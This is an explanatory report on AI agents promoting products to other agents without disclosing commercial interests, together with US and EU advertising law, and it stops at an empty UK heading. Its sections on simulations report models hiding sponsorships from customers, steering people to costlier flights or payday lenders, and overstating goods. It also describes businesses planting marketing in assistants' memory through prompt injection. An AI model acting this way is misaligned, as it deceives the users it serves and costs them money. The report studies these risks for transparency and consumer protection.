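# Undisclosed commercial persuasion between AI agents

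## How does one AI agent advertise to another, and what can it leave undisclosed?

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that pursues a goal through several steps, using tools and exchanging messages. People now use agents to compare products, choose among them and sometimes pay. Sellers also have agents, as do companies that earn money by sending buyers to sellers. When one of these commercial agents recommends a product to a buyer's agent, the recommendation is a form of advertising that perhaps only a program will read. Undisclosed commercial persuasion between AI agents means making such a recommendation without stating the commercial interest behind it.

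Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to find and book two nights at a quiet hotel in Lisbon, close to the conference centre, for no more than €180 a night. The agent narrows the choice to three hotels, the Station, the Garden and the Harbour, and asks another company's travel-advice agent which to book. The adviser recommends the Harbour, mentioning its thick windows and the short walk to the conference. It leaves out that the Harbour pays it 15 per cent of the price of every booking, while the other two hotels pay it nothing.

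The traveller here is the principal, the person or firm an agent acts for. The traveller's agent is the receiving agent, because it reads the promotion. The adviser is the promoting agent, and more specifically a paid intermediary, because it appears to advise but a seller rewards it for what it recommends. The commission is a material connection, the usual term in advertising law for a tie between recommender and seller that could affect how much weight the recommendation deserves.

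*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes a hypothetical travel-booking agent that reserves a more expensive affiliated hotel and never mentions cheaper, better-reviewed ones. In that example, the traveller's own agent has the conflict of interest. In the Lisbon case, the traveller's agent can be entirely loyal and still book the wrong hotel, because the advice it received was biased.

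### How a recommendation reaches the model

An agent runs on the same kind of language model as a chatbot. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that a chatbot returns text and waits for the next prompt, while an agent can call outside tools, keep information from one task to the next and coordinate with other agents.

In the Lisbon case, the agent works roughly as follows. The traveller's request enters the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. The agent's software adds the developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools, each with a short description. The model outputs a request to use one of these tools, such as a hotel search with dates and a price limit. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the context. The model continues from there, opening a hotel's web page, sending a question to the travel adviser and receiving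 the reply. Finally, it either books or returns to the traveller for approval.

Nearly everything in that loop arrives as text. Developers typically tag which parts came from the developer, the user or a tool. These tags don't record payment, so the adviser's reply gets the same tag whether or not a hotel paid for it. Tool descriptions have a similar weakness, since whoever supplies a tool usually writes its description. A booking service can describe itself as the most trusted source for Lisbon hotels, and the model will read that claim before it searches for anything.

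Layout helps a person recognize an advertisement on a web page, since the ad may sit in a shaded box or a separate column. Some agents work from screenshots and can still see the layout, but many others receive only the page's text, without the shading or position. The word "Sponsored" may remain if it was part of the text, or disappear if the site drew it as an image. Even if it remains, it may be unclear which of three hotels it applies to. The model may end up with one sentence about guests praising the quiet rooms at the Garden and a similar one about the Harbour, with no sign that the Harbour paid for the second.

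### Three routes for a promotion

The traveller's agent might talk directly to an agent that the Harbour runs. Such products exist, though their makers present them as a way to talk to people. Google's Business Agent for Leads, which PPC Land describes as an open beta in the United States, lets a prospective customer ask questions inside an advertisement and get answers drawn from the advertiser's own material. OpenAI announced a test of a similar format, Sponsored Agents, on 16 September 2026. In *Reimagining advertising with AI*, OpenAI says that a person who clicks an ad in ChatGPT can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. Schwartz (2026) reports in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* that the conversation is labelled and stays separate from ChatGPT's own answers. A buyer's agent that can type into a chat window could in principle hold the same conversation.

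On this direct route the commercial interest is fairly plain, since a hotel's agent can be expected to favour the hotel. It is less plain if the agent has a neutral name such as "Lisbon Stay Concierge". Even an agent whose name identifies the hotel can leave part of the interest undisclosed, for instance by not saying that the hotel has set it to push its highest-margin rooms.

A paid intermediary is harder to read, because advice is what the traveller's agent came for. Two nights at the Harbour at €170 come to €340, of which the adviser keeps €51. It earns nothing if the traveller stays at the Garden. Whether the €51 changed the recommendation is another matter, and the Harbour may really be the best of the three. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence in a way that keeps the payment apart from its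 effect:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the promoted product, u is the user's preferences and c is the situation. The term do(π) means that a commercial intervention is in place, and do(∅) means that there is none. The formula gives the change in the probability that the system recommends or selects the product. If the adviser would recommend the Harbour to 60 of 100 similar travellers with the commission and to 35 without it, the influence is 25 percentage points. The traveller's agent sees one recommendation, which may read the same with or without the commission. If the commission were disclosed, the agent could learn that the adviser has a reason to be biased, but not the size of the bias, which the adviser's operator may never have measured.

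An intermediary can also have a commercial interest in what it recommends without any outside payment. A platform may favour its own products, which Qiu and Mei call platform self-preferencing and treat separately from paid advertising. If the adviser's parent company owned the Harbour, the statement "no hotel paid for this recommendation" could be true and still mislead. Genasci Smith and colleagues raise the same worry about Amazon's shopping agent. They write that users do not learn how it weighs Amazon's products against alternatives, or whether profit margins and advertising relationships affect its recommendations.

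The Harbour's remaining option is to skip conversation and place promotional text where agents will read it, such as in its product listing, on its own site or in an article it has paid for. Much of this is ordinary trade. Google has announced dozens of new data fields in Merchant Center, its service for retailers' product information, to help shoppers find products through AI Mode (its conversational search), its Gemini assistant and its Business Agent. Retailers fill in these fields with details such as compatible accessories and answers to common product questions. The broader practice of trying to make chosen sources more visible in AI answers is called generative engine optimisation. Qiu and Mei cite experiments by Allouah and colleagues in which sellers shifted market share among shopping agents by changing their product descriptions.

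Placed text can also lose its disclosure when an agent summarises it, even if the publisher labelled it properly and the agent has no interest of its own to declare. Say the Harbour pays a magazine for an article, and the magazine prints "advertisement feature" at the top. The travel adviser, which in this version takes no commission, summarises the article and drops the heading. The traveller's agent then receives the sentence "travel writers recommend the Harbour" from a source with no stake in the matter.

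All of this is persuasion, in the sense that the text gives the receiving agent reasons or impressions to weigh. In prompt injection, by contrast, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an order on a hotel page to ignore the price limit and book the Harbour. A security filter built to catch such orders isn't designed to stop a flattering sentence about thick windows, which may well be true. Qiu and Mei draw a related distinction between remedies, matching paid advertising with disclosure, self-preferencing with antitrust enforcement, and adversarial steering by outsiders with platform security.

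### What a disclosure can state

A disclosure, in words or in a data field, can cover four facts: that the speaker is an AI, that the message is promotional, who paid for it, and on what terms. An agent can disclose one of these without disclosing the others. For example, an adviser that introduces itself as an AI travel assistant hasn't disclosed whether anyone paid for its recommendations. If it adds "this reply contains sponsored content", it still hasn't disclosed which hotel paid.

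The terms of a commercial relationship matter most when the agent poses as an adviser. Suppose it calls the Harbour "a partner". If the hotel pays a flat yearly fee to be listed, the adviser earns nothing extra from this booking, though it may still want to keep the hotel as a client. A 15 per cent commission gives it a direct reason to steer the customer to the Harbour. If all three hotels paid the same percentage, the adviser would have little reason to favour the Harbour in particular, but it would still earn more from an expensive room than a cheaper one, and more from any booking than from none.

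The table sets out what the traveller's agent would know on each route if the other side volunteered nothing.

| Route | Speaker is an AI | Message is promotional | Who paid | On what terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Harbour's own agent | Often apparent; missing if the agent uses a staff member's name | Apparent from the hotel's name; missing under a neutral one | The hotel, once its identity is known | Missing, including any push towards costlier rooms |
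| The paid travel adviser | Often apparent | Missing; the message reads as advice | Missing | Missing |
| Text placed for agents to read | Missing; a person or an AI may have written it | Apparent on the hotel's own site; missing elsewhere unless a label survives copying | Missing where the text appears under another name | Missing |

A familiar form of disclosure is the sponsored label, a short tag such as "Sponsored" or "Ad" attached to a single item. It suits a promotion that names a product. Qiu and Mei rank product mentions as the most visible of four tiers of influence; the others are framing, redirecting behaviour and shaping preferences over the long term. The travel adviser could use any of these other three without naming the Harbour. It could describe the waterfront, where the Harbour stands, as the only quiet part of Lisbon. It could send the traveller's agent to a booking tool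 that lists only partner hotels. Over many trips, it could influence what the agent has stored about the traveller's tastes. None of these cases offers an obvious item to label.

### Why the question arises now

Many people have used shopping agents. In April 2025 Amazon introduced Buy for Me, which it says buys items from other brands' sites for the customer. In May 2026 the company combined its assistants Rufus and Alexa+ into Alexa for Shopping. According to Amazon (2026), more than 300 million customers used Rufus in 2025, and the merged assistant can automatically find deals, fill carts, make routine purchases and buy an item at a target price.

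Advertising entered AI assistants over much the same period. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a trial on 9 February for logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and Go tiers. By 31 August, the ad business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, dated 21 October, reported a total of 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers and over 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users. Google is extending ads in AI Mode to ten more countries and, in the United States, showing sponsored results after follow-up questions, according to Sood's *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (29 October 2026). It has also been testing sponsored travel formats in AI Mode.

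So far the large companies have mostly kept paid and unpaid material apart. OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that they are labelled and "visually separated from the organic answer". Qiu and Mei, surveying the field in May 2026, found a similar separation in Microsoft's Copilot, while Anthropic had promised to keep its Claude assistant free of ads. They knew of no publicly documented system that auctioned places inside the generated answer. Some newer formats separate the two less clearly. Google is testing ads that show the advertiser's own text beside an explanation of the product written by Google's Gemini model. Google calls the explanation independent, and both appear under one "Sponsored" label.

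These arrangements assume a human customer looking at a screen, and visual separation does little for an agent that receives only text. It is less clear how often agents already sell to one another without people watching. In the advertising trade, where agents buy and sell ad space, *Explaining agentic AI* (Rijo, 2026) places nearly every deployment in the two lowest of the OECD's four levels of autonomy, in which the system either only recommends, or acts once a person has approved. Approval is a limited safeguard against hidden payment, because a traveller who approves the Lisbon booking sees a hotel, a price and perhaps some reasons, but will not see the commission if the traveller's agent never learned of it.

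## Do AI agents hide or distort commercial interests when they sell?

In simulations, language models told to favour a sponsor usually don't disclose the sponsorship in their replies, even without instructions to hide it. They seldom misdescribe the product unless their instructions permit or require it. The evidence on sponsorship comes from replies written for people, though, and researchers know very little about how often agents in real markets promote products to other agents without disclosing who is paying for the promotion.

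### Business-run agents in ChatGPT

OpenAI's Sponsored Agents, which it is still testing, are commercial agents deployed with a label. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Business Agent Conversation Campaign Type* (2026) reported on 31 July that Juozas Kaziukėnas had found a campaign type called "Agent" in the ads manager, open only to select advertisers. According to MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click*, ChatGPT first crawls the advertiser's website and builds a profile of the business. The advertiser then writes instructions for the agent and can connect it to product listings, live business data and forms that collect customers' details. *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026) reported that the September test involved only some US advertisers and that OpenAI keeps these conversations separate from the user's earlier chats.

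A person who clicks the Harbour's ad can see from the label that the conversation is promotional, but not what the hotel has instructed its agent to push. These reports cover how OpenAI builds and labels the agents, but not how truthful the agents are in use. They also don't cover what a buyer's agent would receive if it opened such a chat, including whether the advertising label would reach it as text.

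### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

Microsoft (2026) found businesses planting favourable recommendations in the memory that people's AI assistants keep between conversations. The businesses published buttons and links that offered to have an assistant summarise a page, but the request sent to the assistant also told it to remember the company as a trusted source, or something similar. A user who clicked would get the summary and might never check what the assistant had stored.

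Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct examples from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. In the most aggressive examples, companies tried to insert whole passages of marketing copy, including product features. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, whose makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

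The figures count only attempts. Microsoft did not measure how many assistants stored the text or how many recommendations changed, and it reports that success varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Copilot. The sample covers only links that passed through email, so it can't be used to estimate how common the practice is across the web. It does show that ordinary companies with reputations to lose were willing to try to influence an assistant without its user's knowledge.

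The method is prompt injection, since the text gives the assistant an order, but the purpose is marketing. It could also make an unpaid assistant a promoter. Suppose the Lisbon travel adviser takes no commission, but someone has planted a line in its memory naming the Harbour as the best hotel for conference visitors. The adviser recommends the Harbour to the traveller's agent and, if asked whether any hotel pays it, can truthfully say no. The commercial interest entered earlier, when the line was planted, and the adviser has no record that the line is marketing.

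According to IPA's *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*, publishers have begun to sell access to AI readers more openly. TIME, for example, includes sponsored information in machine-readable articles for AI crawlers.

### Models told to favour a sponsor

None of this evidence from deployed systems covers the paid adviser, whose operator knows about the commission and whose model may or may not mention it. The closest evidence for that case is a simulation in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, where Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models from seven families the job of travel assistant on a flight-booking website. In the standing instructions, they named three sponsoring airlines and told the model to prioritise their flights, without saying whether to disclose the sponsorship.

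The customers were simulated humans, and no second agent took part. Each request was a short stock text about someone who needed to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, followed by a line about the person's work.

In the first experiment, the model had to recommend one of two flights. The sponsored flight cost between $1,200 and $1,500, the other cost between $500 and $699, and their schedules were broadly similar. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. On average, models recommended it to 64 per cent of customers with high-status jobs, such as neurosurgery, and to 49 per cent of those with jobs such as fast food or warehouse work.

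A follow-up experiment told the model how much commission the booking company would earn (1, 10 or 20 per cent of the ticket price) and how much money the customer had. Wu and colleagues then fitted this equation to each model's choices:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β · (cₙ − cₛ)/w + γ · r · cₛ)

Here cₛ and cₙ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, w is the customer's wealth and r is the commission rate. The function σ converts the sum in brackets into a probability. α is the model's general tendency to favour the sponsored flight. The weight β measures how strongly the model responds to the extra cost as a share of the customer's wealth, and γ measures how strongly it responds to the company's commission. On a $1,300 ticket, the commission r · cₛ ranges from $13 to $260.

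After putting the two quantities on a comparable scale, Wu and colleagues found that most models responded to the customer's wealth, but less consistently to the commission. For DeepSeek-V3.1, when asked to reason before answering, β was 0.72 and γ only 0.03. Some models recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission had little room to raise the rate further. Still, for many models the request to favour certain airlines seems to have mattered more than the size of the commission. If that holds for the Lisbon adviser, a traveller's agent that learned the commission was 15 per cent rather than 5 per cent would know more about the operator's incentive, but not much more about how far the model had biased its advice. However, an operator could write stronger instructions for hotels that pay more.

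The second experiment bears more directly on disclosure. The customer now asked to book the cheaper, unsponsored flight by name. The researchers used a language model to check whether each reply brought up the sponsored flight anyway and, if so, how it described it. They detected no false statements about price, duration or stops, and most of the stronger models gave the sponsored flight's price. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they left out the sponsorship 65 per cent of the time on average.

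The next table gives results for five of the models. The ranges cover different reasoning settings and types of customer, and the last two columns count only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight (first experiment) | Described it more favourably than the requested flight | Left out the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 93–97% | 35–38% |
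| Qwen3 Next 80B | 70% | 53–77% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 18–51% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 3–34% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 0–4% | 95–100% |

Among these five, the model that favoured the sponsor most was the one that disclosed most often. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never talked up the sponsored flight, yet it nearly always omitted the sponsorship when it mentioned that flight. Silence about a sponsor is therefore a poor guide to how biased the advice is. (How often Claude mentioned the sponsored flight at all is uncertain, because the paper's text gives 28 to 50 per cent and its table 56 to 90 per cent.)

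Wu and colleagues call the omission "concealment", which suggests an intention that their data can't show. The model had been told that the airline was a sponsor and left this out. It may have treated its operator's instructions as private or simply answered the request as briefly as it could, but in either case the customer wasn't told about the sponsorship.

Adding a line to a model's instructions might fix this, but the effect needs to be tested. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, though many still did so sometimes. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, often over 90 per cent of the time. These tests covered only the choice of flight, so they don't show whether an instruction to disclose the sponsorship would have worked.

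A third experiment involved a more harmful product, payday loans. The simulated user was short of money for an expense such as rent or a car repair. The instructions named two payday lenders as sponsors and asked the model to promote them when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. Although this condition appears to protect the user, all of the ten models tested except Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lenders at least 60 per cent of the time.

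The most recent models in the study date from late 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. It is also unclear whether a model would disclose more to another agent than to a person. An agent might ask directly about payment, which the study's scripted customers never did. But a model that omits a sponsorship from a short reply to a person has no obvious reason to mention it in a short reply to an agent.

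### Selling to other agents

In two simulations, both the buyers and the sellers are AI agents. The simulations test whether selling agents make false claims about what they are selling. This is related to hiding commercial interests but separate from it, since neither simulation includes sponsorship or a paid adviser.

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a second-hand marketplace where 100 agents listed goods, sent messages, haggled and rated one another. After 30 simulated days, they put one of five models in control of 20 of the agents for another week: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They repeated this in three separate markets. The ordinary instructions told agents to list only items they owned and to describe their condition truthfully.

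Under these instructions, the tested sellers mostly described their goods correctly, overstating an item's condition only nine times across all fifteen runs. In its recorded reasoning, GPT-5.4 considered doing so for 72 items, and it tried it with two. Sellers more often promised one item to several buyers. There were 71 attempts, and every model did it. Attempts rose to 107 when the researchers added sales targets and deadlines without asking anyone to break a rule. The instructions explicitly covered truthful descriptions, but the sellers had to keep track of their own promises because the platform did not reserve an item once a seller had accepted an offer.

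The researchers also told the sellers to exploit other traders, for example by overstating an item's condition or listing goods they did not own. Attempts to overstate condition rose from two to 677 for GPT-5.4 but fell from four to three for GPT-5.5. Across all five models, the share of agreed sales that went through with a missing or overstated item rose from 15.4 to 33.4 per cent. An operator could therefore get a dishonest selling agent from some of these models by asking for one.

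The market that ran entirely on DeepSeek-V4-Pro resisted one kind of false claim quite well. Agents tried 274 times to claim a reputation that the platform's records did not support, and the agents that received these claims never responded. This may be partly because agents could look up one another's profiles. A traveller's agent has no comparable record of an adviser's commissions.

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, removed the instruction to be truthful. Ten selling agents and ten buying agents, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds, and the researchers ran the whole market five times. Sellers knew the true quality of each item, while buyers saw only the advertised quality, a fixed price and the seller's ratings. The seller's profit on each item was

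Π = P(advertised quality) − C(true quality) − δ · E(advertised quality)

where P is the price, C the production cost and E a deposit that the seller forfeits if a buyer successfully challenges a guaranteed claim. The term δ is 1 if that happens and 0 otherwise. A good item cost $4 to make and sold for $8, and a poor one cost $2 and sold for $3. An honest seller therefore made $4 on a good item and $1 on a poor one, while a seller who passed off a poor item as good made $6.

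When ratings were the only safeguard, sellers misrepresented an average of 45.8 of the roughly 357 items sold per run, or about 13 per cent. In a second version of the market, sellers could back a claim with an $8 deposit, so a successfully challenged fake lost them $2 instead of making them $6. Misrepresented sales fell to 14.0 per run, or about 3 per cent of a larger total. Lei and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Mehta and colleagues found the same pattern with language models selling to human buyers.

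Lei and colleagues conclude that agents exploit weak rating systems without being told to, but their instructions to the sellers came close to suggesting it. The instructions made profit the sellers' only objective, allowed them to advertise any quality regardless of the true one, and listed the profit from passing off a poor item as good among the worked examples. Lei and colleagues also calculated that the most profitable strategy was to misrepresent every item, because buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer and bad ratings did not reduce a seller's profit. By comparison, 13 per cent is low. GPT-4o may have held back out of something like honesty, or it may have failed to work out the best strategy.

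In interviews during the paper's simulation, every seller said that it would switch to low quality to maximise its profit if the market were about to close. This result calls for particular caution as evidence of deception. The question offered two answers and didn't mention advertising, and selling a poor item is deceptive only if the seller advertises it as good. When another question offered the option "I plan to act dishonestly", sellers chose it only about 16 per cent of the time.

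In both markets, a buyer could discover the deception. In BazaarBench, a buyer who met the seller could inspect the item before confirming the purchase. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earnings assuming that an inspecting buyer would reject a missing or overstated item, the gain from exploiting others nearly vanished. Average weekly earnings were $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under the hostile ones, compared with $20 and $33 before the adjustment. In Lei and colleagues' market, the deposit worked because buyers learned the true quality after paying. The traveller who stays at the Harbour will find out whether the room is quiet, but the stay won't reveal the adviser's €51. Inspections, ratings and deposits depend on the buyer eventually finding out, so their success against false product claims may not carry over to hidden payments.

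### How much is known about real markets

There is very little direct evidence of undisclosed promotion between agents in real markets. In Microsoft's real-world cases, web pages and emails delivered the instructions, and the immediate victim was usually an assistant talking to a person. OpenAI's business-run agents are also real, but OpenAI labels them and designed them for human customers. The simulated markets have agents on both sides but no hidden sponsors. None of these sources measured promotional posts on social networks for AI agents, where one agent could advertise to many others at once.

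Real trade between agents has begun on a small scale. Wang and colleagues describe Project Deal, a one-week experiment in which agents traded real goods for their users and Anthropic examined how the choice of model affected the deals users got. They also cite Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that tested manipulation. By their account, neither project checked the agents' claims against records of what was true.

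The lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that the practice is rare, because a hidden commission leaves few traces. Microsoft could find planted recommendations because the wording was in links that its security systems could read. In the Lisbon case, a researcher with a full transcript of the two agents' conversation would see a question about hotels and a plausible answer. The researcher would also need the adviser's contract with the Harbour to show that the adviser had left something out, and would have to compare recommendations with and without the payment to show that it had changed the advice. Only the adviser's operator can easily do either, and it has little reason to publish the results.

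## What does advertising law require sellers to disclose to people?

Regulators were dealing with hidden payments for recommendations long before AI agents existed, and they wrote their rules for human readers. The main rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom require disclosure when a person could mistake a commercial message for something else, such as a news article, a search result or independent advice. They don't require sellers to disclose a commercial purpose that is already obvious, so a hotel that praises its rooms on its own website doesn't have to add that it wants bookings.

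Suppose the Lisbon traveller consults the travel adviser directly and reads its reply. In all three places, the adviser would probably have to say that the Harbour pays it, but not that the rate is 15 per cent. Whether the same rules cover a reply that only software reads is a separate question.

### How the United States defines deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. The test has three parts:

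1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. The consumers it is likely to mislead are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, which the FTC explains as "likely to affect the consumer's conduct or decision with regard to a product".

A practice is deceptive if it misleads even a significant minority of reasonable consumers. If an advertiser targets a particular group, the FTC judges reasonableness from that group's point of view. The agency doesn't need to prove that anyone suffered actual injury, according to an outline of FTC law from NYIPLA, a New York association of intellectual property lawyers.

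The test replaced an older one, under which an advertisement was unlawful if it had the "tendency and capacity" to mislead. In *Southwest Sunsites v. FTC*, sellers accused by the agency of selling nearly worthless land challenged the change. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 1986, reasoning that the new test was harder for the FTC to meet than the old one.

A true statement can still fail the test. In advertisements about children's need for calcium, Kraft said it made each of its cheese slices from five ounces of milk. This was true, but processing removed about 30 per cent of the milk's calcium. The FTC found that people would think a slice had as much calcium as the milk, and an appeals court upheld the agency's order against Kraft in 1992.

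The adviser's recommendation could mislead in a similar way, even if everything it says about the Harbour is true. A traveller who asks for advice can reasonably assume that the answer reflects the adviser's view of which hotel suits them, and the adviser hasn't disclosed the commission, which is a reason to doubt this. The omission is probably material, since a traveller who knew about the commission might reconsider the Garden.

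### Paid recommendations and the Endorsement Guides

The FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), or Endorsement Guides, apply this test to recommendations. An endorsement is a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. The endorser's connection to the seller must be disclosed if it "might materially affect the weight or credibility" of the endorsement and the audience would not reasonably expect it. Because of the second condition, an actor in a television commercial doesn't have to mention a fee, but a travel adviser probably does. The Guides are the FTC's interpretation of Section 5 rather than a separate law, so the agency still has to prove deception in each case.

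The connection can be ownership rather than payment. In 2017, the FTC brought its first case against individual influencers, Trevor Martin and Thomas Cassell. They had posted videos of themselves gambling on a website called CSGO Lotto without disclosing that they owned the company behind it. The settlement order required them to disclose such connections clearly in future. By the same reasoning, the adviser would have to disclose that its parent company owned the Harbour, even if the Harbour paid it nothing for a booking. Since October 2024, a separate FTC rule has forbidden businesses to present review sites they control as independent.

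A disclosure must explain the nature of the connection well enough for consumers to judge its significance, but it doesn't have to give every detail. Calling the Harbour "a partner" would probably be too vague. "We earn a commission if you book the Harbour" should be enough, without the rate or the €51. The disclosure must also be hard to miss. The FTC said in its 2023 revision that online disclosures "must be unavoidable" to be effective, so a line in the adviser's terms of service wouldn't count.

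Disclosing a payment may not be enough if the payment bought the recommendation itself. In one of the Guides' examples, a website ranks trampolines in its reviews. If manufacturers pay for higher rankings, the rankings are deceptive, even if the site never claims to be independent. If manufacturers pay the site for something else, it must disclose the payments clearly. Either rule could apply to the Lisbon adviser, depending on whether the commission changed its choice of hotel, which outsiders can rarely check.

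### Advertisements that look like articles or search results

Native advertising is paid content made to look like the unpaid content around it. The FTC's 2015 *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* applied the agency's deception test to this practice. An advertisement that misleads people about its source can be deceptive even if all its product claims are true, because people may trust a claim more when they think an independent writer made it.

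A misleading first contact is still deceptive if the seller tells the truth later. In 1976, the FTC found that salespeople for Encyclopaedia Britannica had got into people's homes by hiding that they had come to sell. It ordered them to present a card stating the purpose of the visit before they went in. The equivalent in online advertising is a label that people see before they click on a paid article, or at least before they start reading it.

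In 2016, the FTC settled its best-known native advertising case, against the department store Lord & Taylor. The store had paid the online magazine Nylon for an article about a new clothing line and had approved the text, but the article did not mention the payment. It had also given 50 fashion influencers a dress and paid each of them between $1,000 and $4,000 to post a photo of themselves in it, without requiring them to disclose that they had been compensated. The FTC acted against the store, which had paid for the promotion, even though others had published it. The Harbour would face similar risks if it paid for a magazine article that ran without the heading "advertisement feature".

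FTC staff had addressed the same problem in search engines some years earlier. In 2002, after a complaint from the campaign group Commercial Alert, they wrote to search companies recommending that they clearly distinguish paid results from the rest. By 2013, staff thought that many search engines had let the distinction fade, and they wrote again to 24 companies, including specialised travel and shopping sites. The new letters recommended both a visual cue, such as a clearly shaded box, and a plain text label placed where people would see it before the advertisement. For search engines that read results aloud, staff recommended speaking the disclosure at a volume and pace that ordinary listeners could follow. Staff adapted the disclosure to the medium, but they still designed it for people.

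These letters are staff guidance and don't bind a court, but the FTC enforced the same principle against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. LendEDU called its rankings objective and said that compensation did not affect them, but the FTC alleged that companies could buy higher positions. In 2020 the operator agreed to pay $350,000 and to stop making such claims. LendEDU was in a similar position to the Lisbon adviser, since people came to it for neutral comparisons and the companies it compared paid it. Unlike the adviser, which has only kept quiet, LendEDU explicitly claimed to be neutral.

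### The European Union

The EU's main rule is in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, the existing rules cover misleading actions and omissions before, during and after a sale, and apply to traders outside the EU who target consumers inside it. The directive protects only consumers, so it wouldn't cover a company booking hotels for its staff.

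Under Article 7(2), a trader misleads by omission if it fails to identify the commercial intent of a practice when that intent is not "already apparent from the context". The omission must also be likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The average consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", a standard that the EU's Court of Justice set out in a 1998 case about the labelling of eggs. A national court can apply this standard without commissioning a survey. In 2024, in a case involving the Italian lender Compass Banca, the Court of Justice added that the average consumer can still have cognitive biases.

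The directive also lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator doesn't need to show that they affect the average consumer. One is using editorial content in the media to promote a product without making clear that a trader has paid for the promotion. In 2021 the court interpreted "paid" broadly in a case about the fashion magazine Grazia, which had published an article inviting readers to a shopping evening at stores run by the retailer Peek & Cloppenburg. The retailer had supplied photographs for the article free of charge. The court held that such a benefit could count as payment if it had a monetary value and a definite link to the article. A free weekend at the Harbour could therefore count as payment to a travel writer.

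Another item on the list, which has applied since 2022, bans search results that don't clearly disclose paid advertisements or payments made specifically for a higher ranking. The amending directive explains that an increased commission can count as such a payment if it leads to a higher ranking, but an ordinary listing fee does not. If the adviser offers a hotel search and lists the Harbour first because of its 15 per cent commission, it has to disclose this. If all three hotels pay the same listing fee and it doesn't affect the order, this item doesn't apply. It is less certain whether a single recommendation in a chat counts as a search result, but if it doesn't, Article 7(2) still covers the hidden commercial intent.

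European authorities had pressed hotel sites on the same point before that item took effect. In 2019, after talks with the European Commission and national regulators, Booking.com agreed to explain how it ranks its results and whether payments from hotels have affected their position.

The e-Commerce Directive of 2000 adds a simpler duty for online services, which must make clear that an advertisement is an advertisement and who is behind it. The directive protects business customers as well as consumers. In 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the German version to a fitness influencer who had promoted a raspberry jam on Instagram. She had to label the post as advertising because the jam's maker had compensated her. The Lisbon adviser would have to label its promotion as advertising and identify the Harbour as the company behind it.

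Article 26 of the Digital Services Act also requires online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, to show in real time that each advertisement is an advertisement, on whose behalf it appears, and who paid for it if that is someone else. They must give the main criteria used to decide who sees it, and let users declare their own commercial posts. In June 2025, the European Commission gave legal force to a set of promises by the marketplace AliExpress, including changes to the transparency of its advertising. A booking marketplace that sold the Harbour a sponsored position would have to follow Article 26, but an adviser that writes its own recommendations might not count as an online platform.

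The European Commission presented its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The act would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Despite its name, it would also cover offline trade, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. The proposal keeps the existing rules on misleading omissions and adds an article on influencers. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), influencers would have to disclose their commercial intent in each communication, using the term "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". The brand would have to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that they comply. Ticinonews' *Stretta UE sugli influencer, stop alla pubblicità nascosta* (2026) reports that influencers could no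 longer hide the disclosure among hashtags or at the bottom of a post.

The proposal defines influencer marketing by the promoter's "popularity among their audience". That fits a travel blogger better than the Lisbon adviser, so the adviser would probably stay under the general rules. A separate article of the proposal covers software that makes contracts for consumers. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that the software's provider would have to disclose payments it receives for proposing a contract. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have not yet taken positions on the proposal.

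### The United Kingdom

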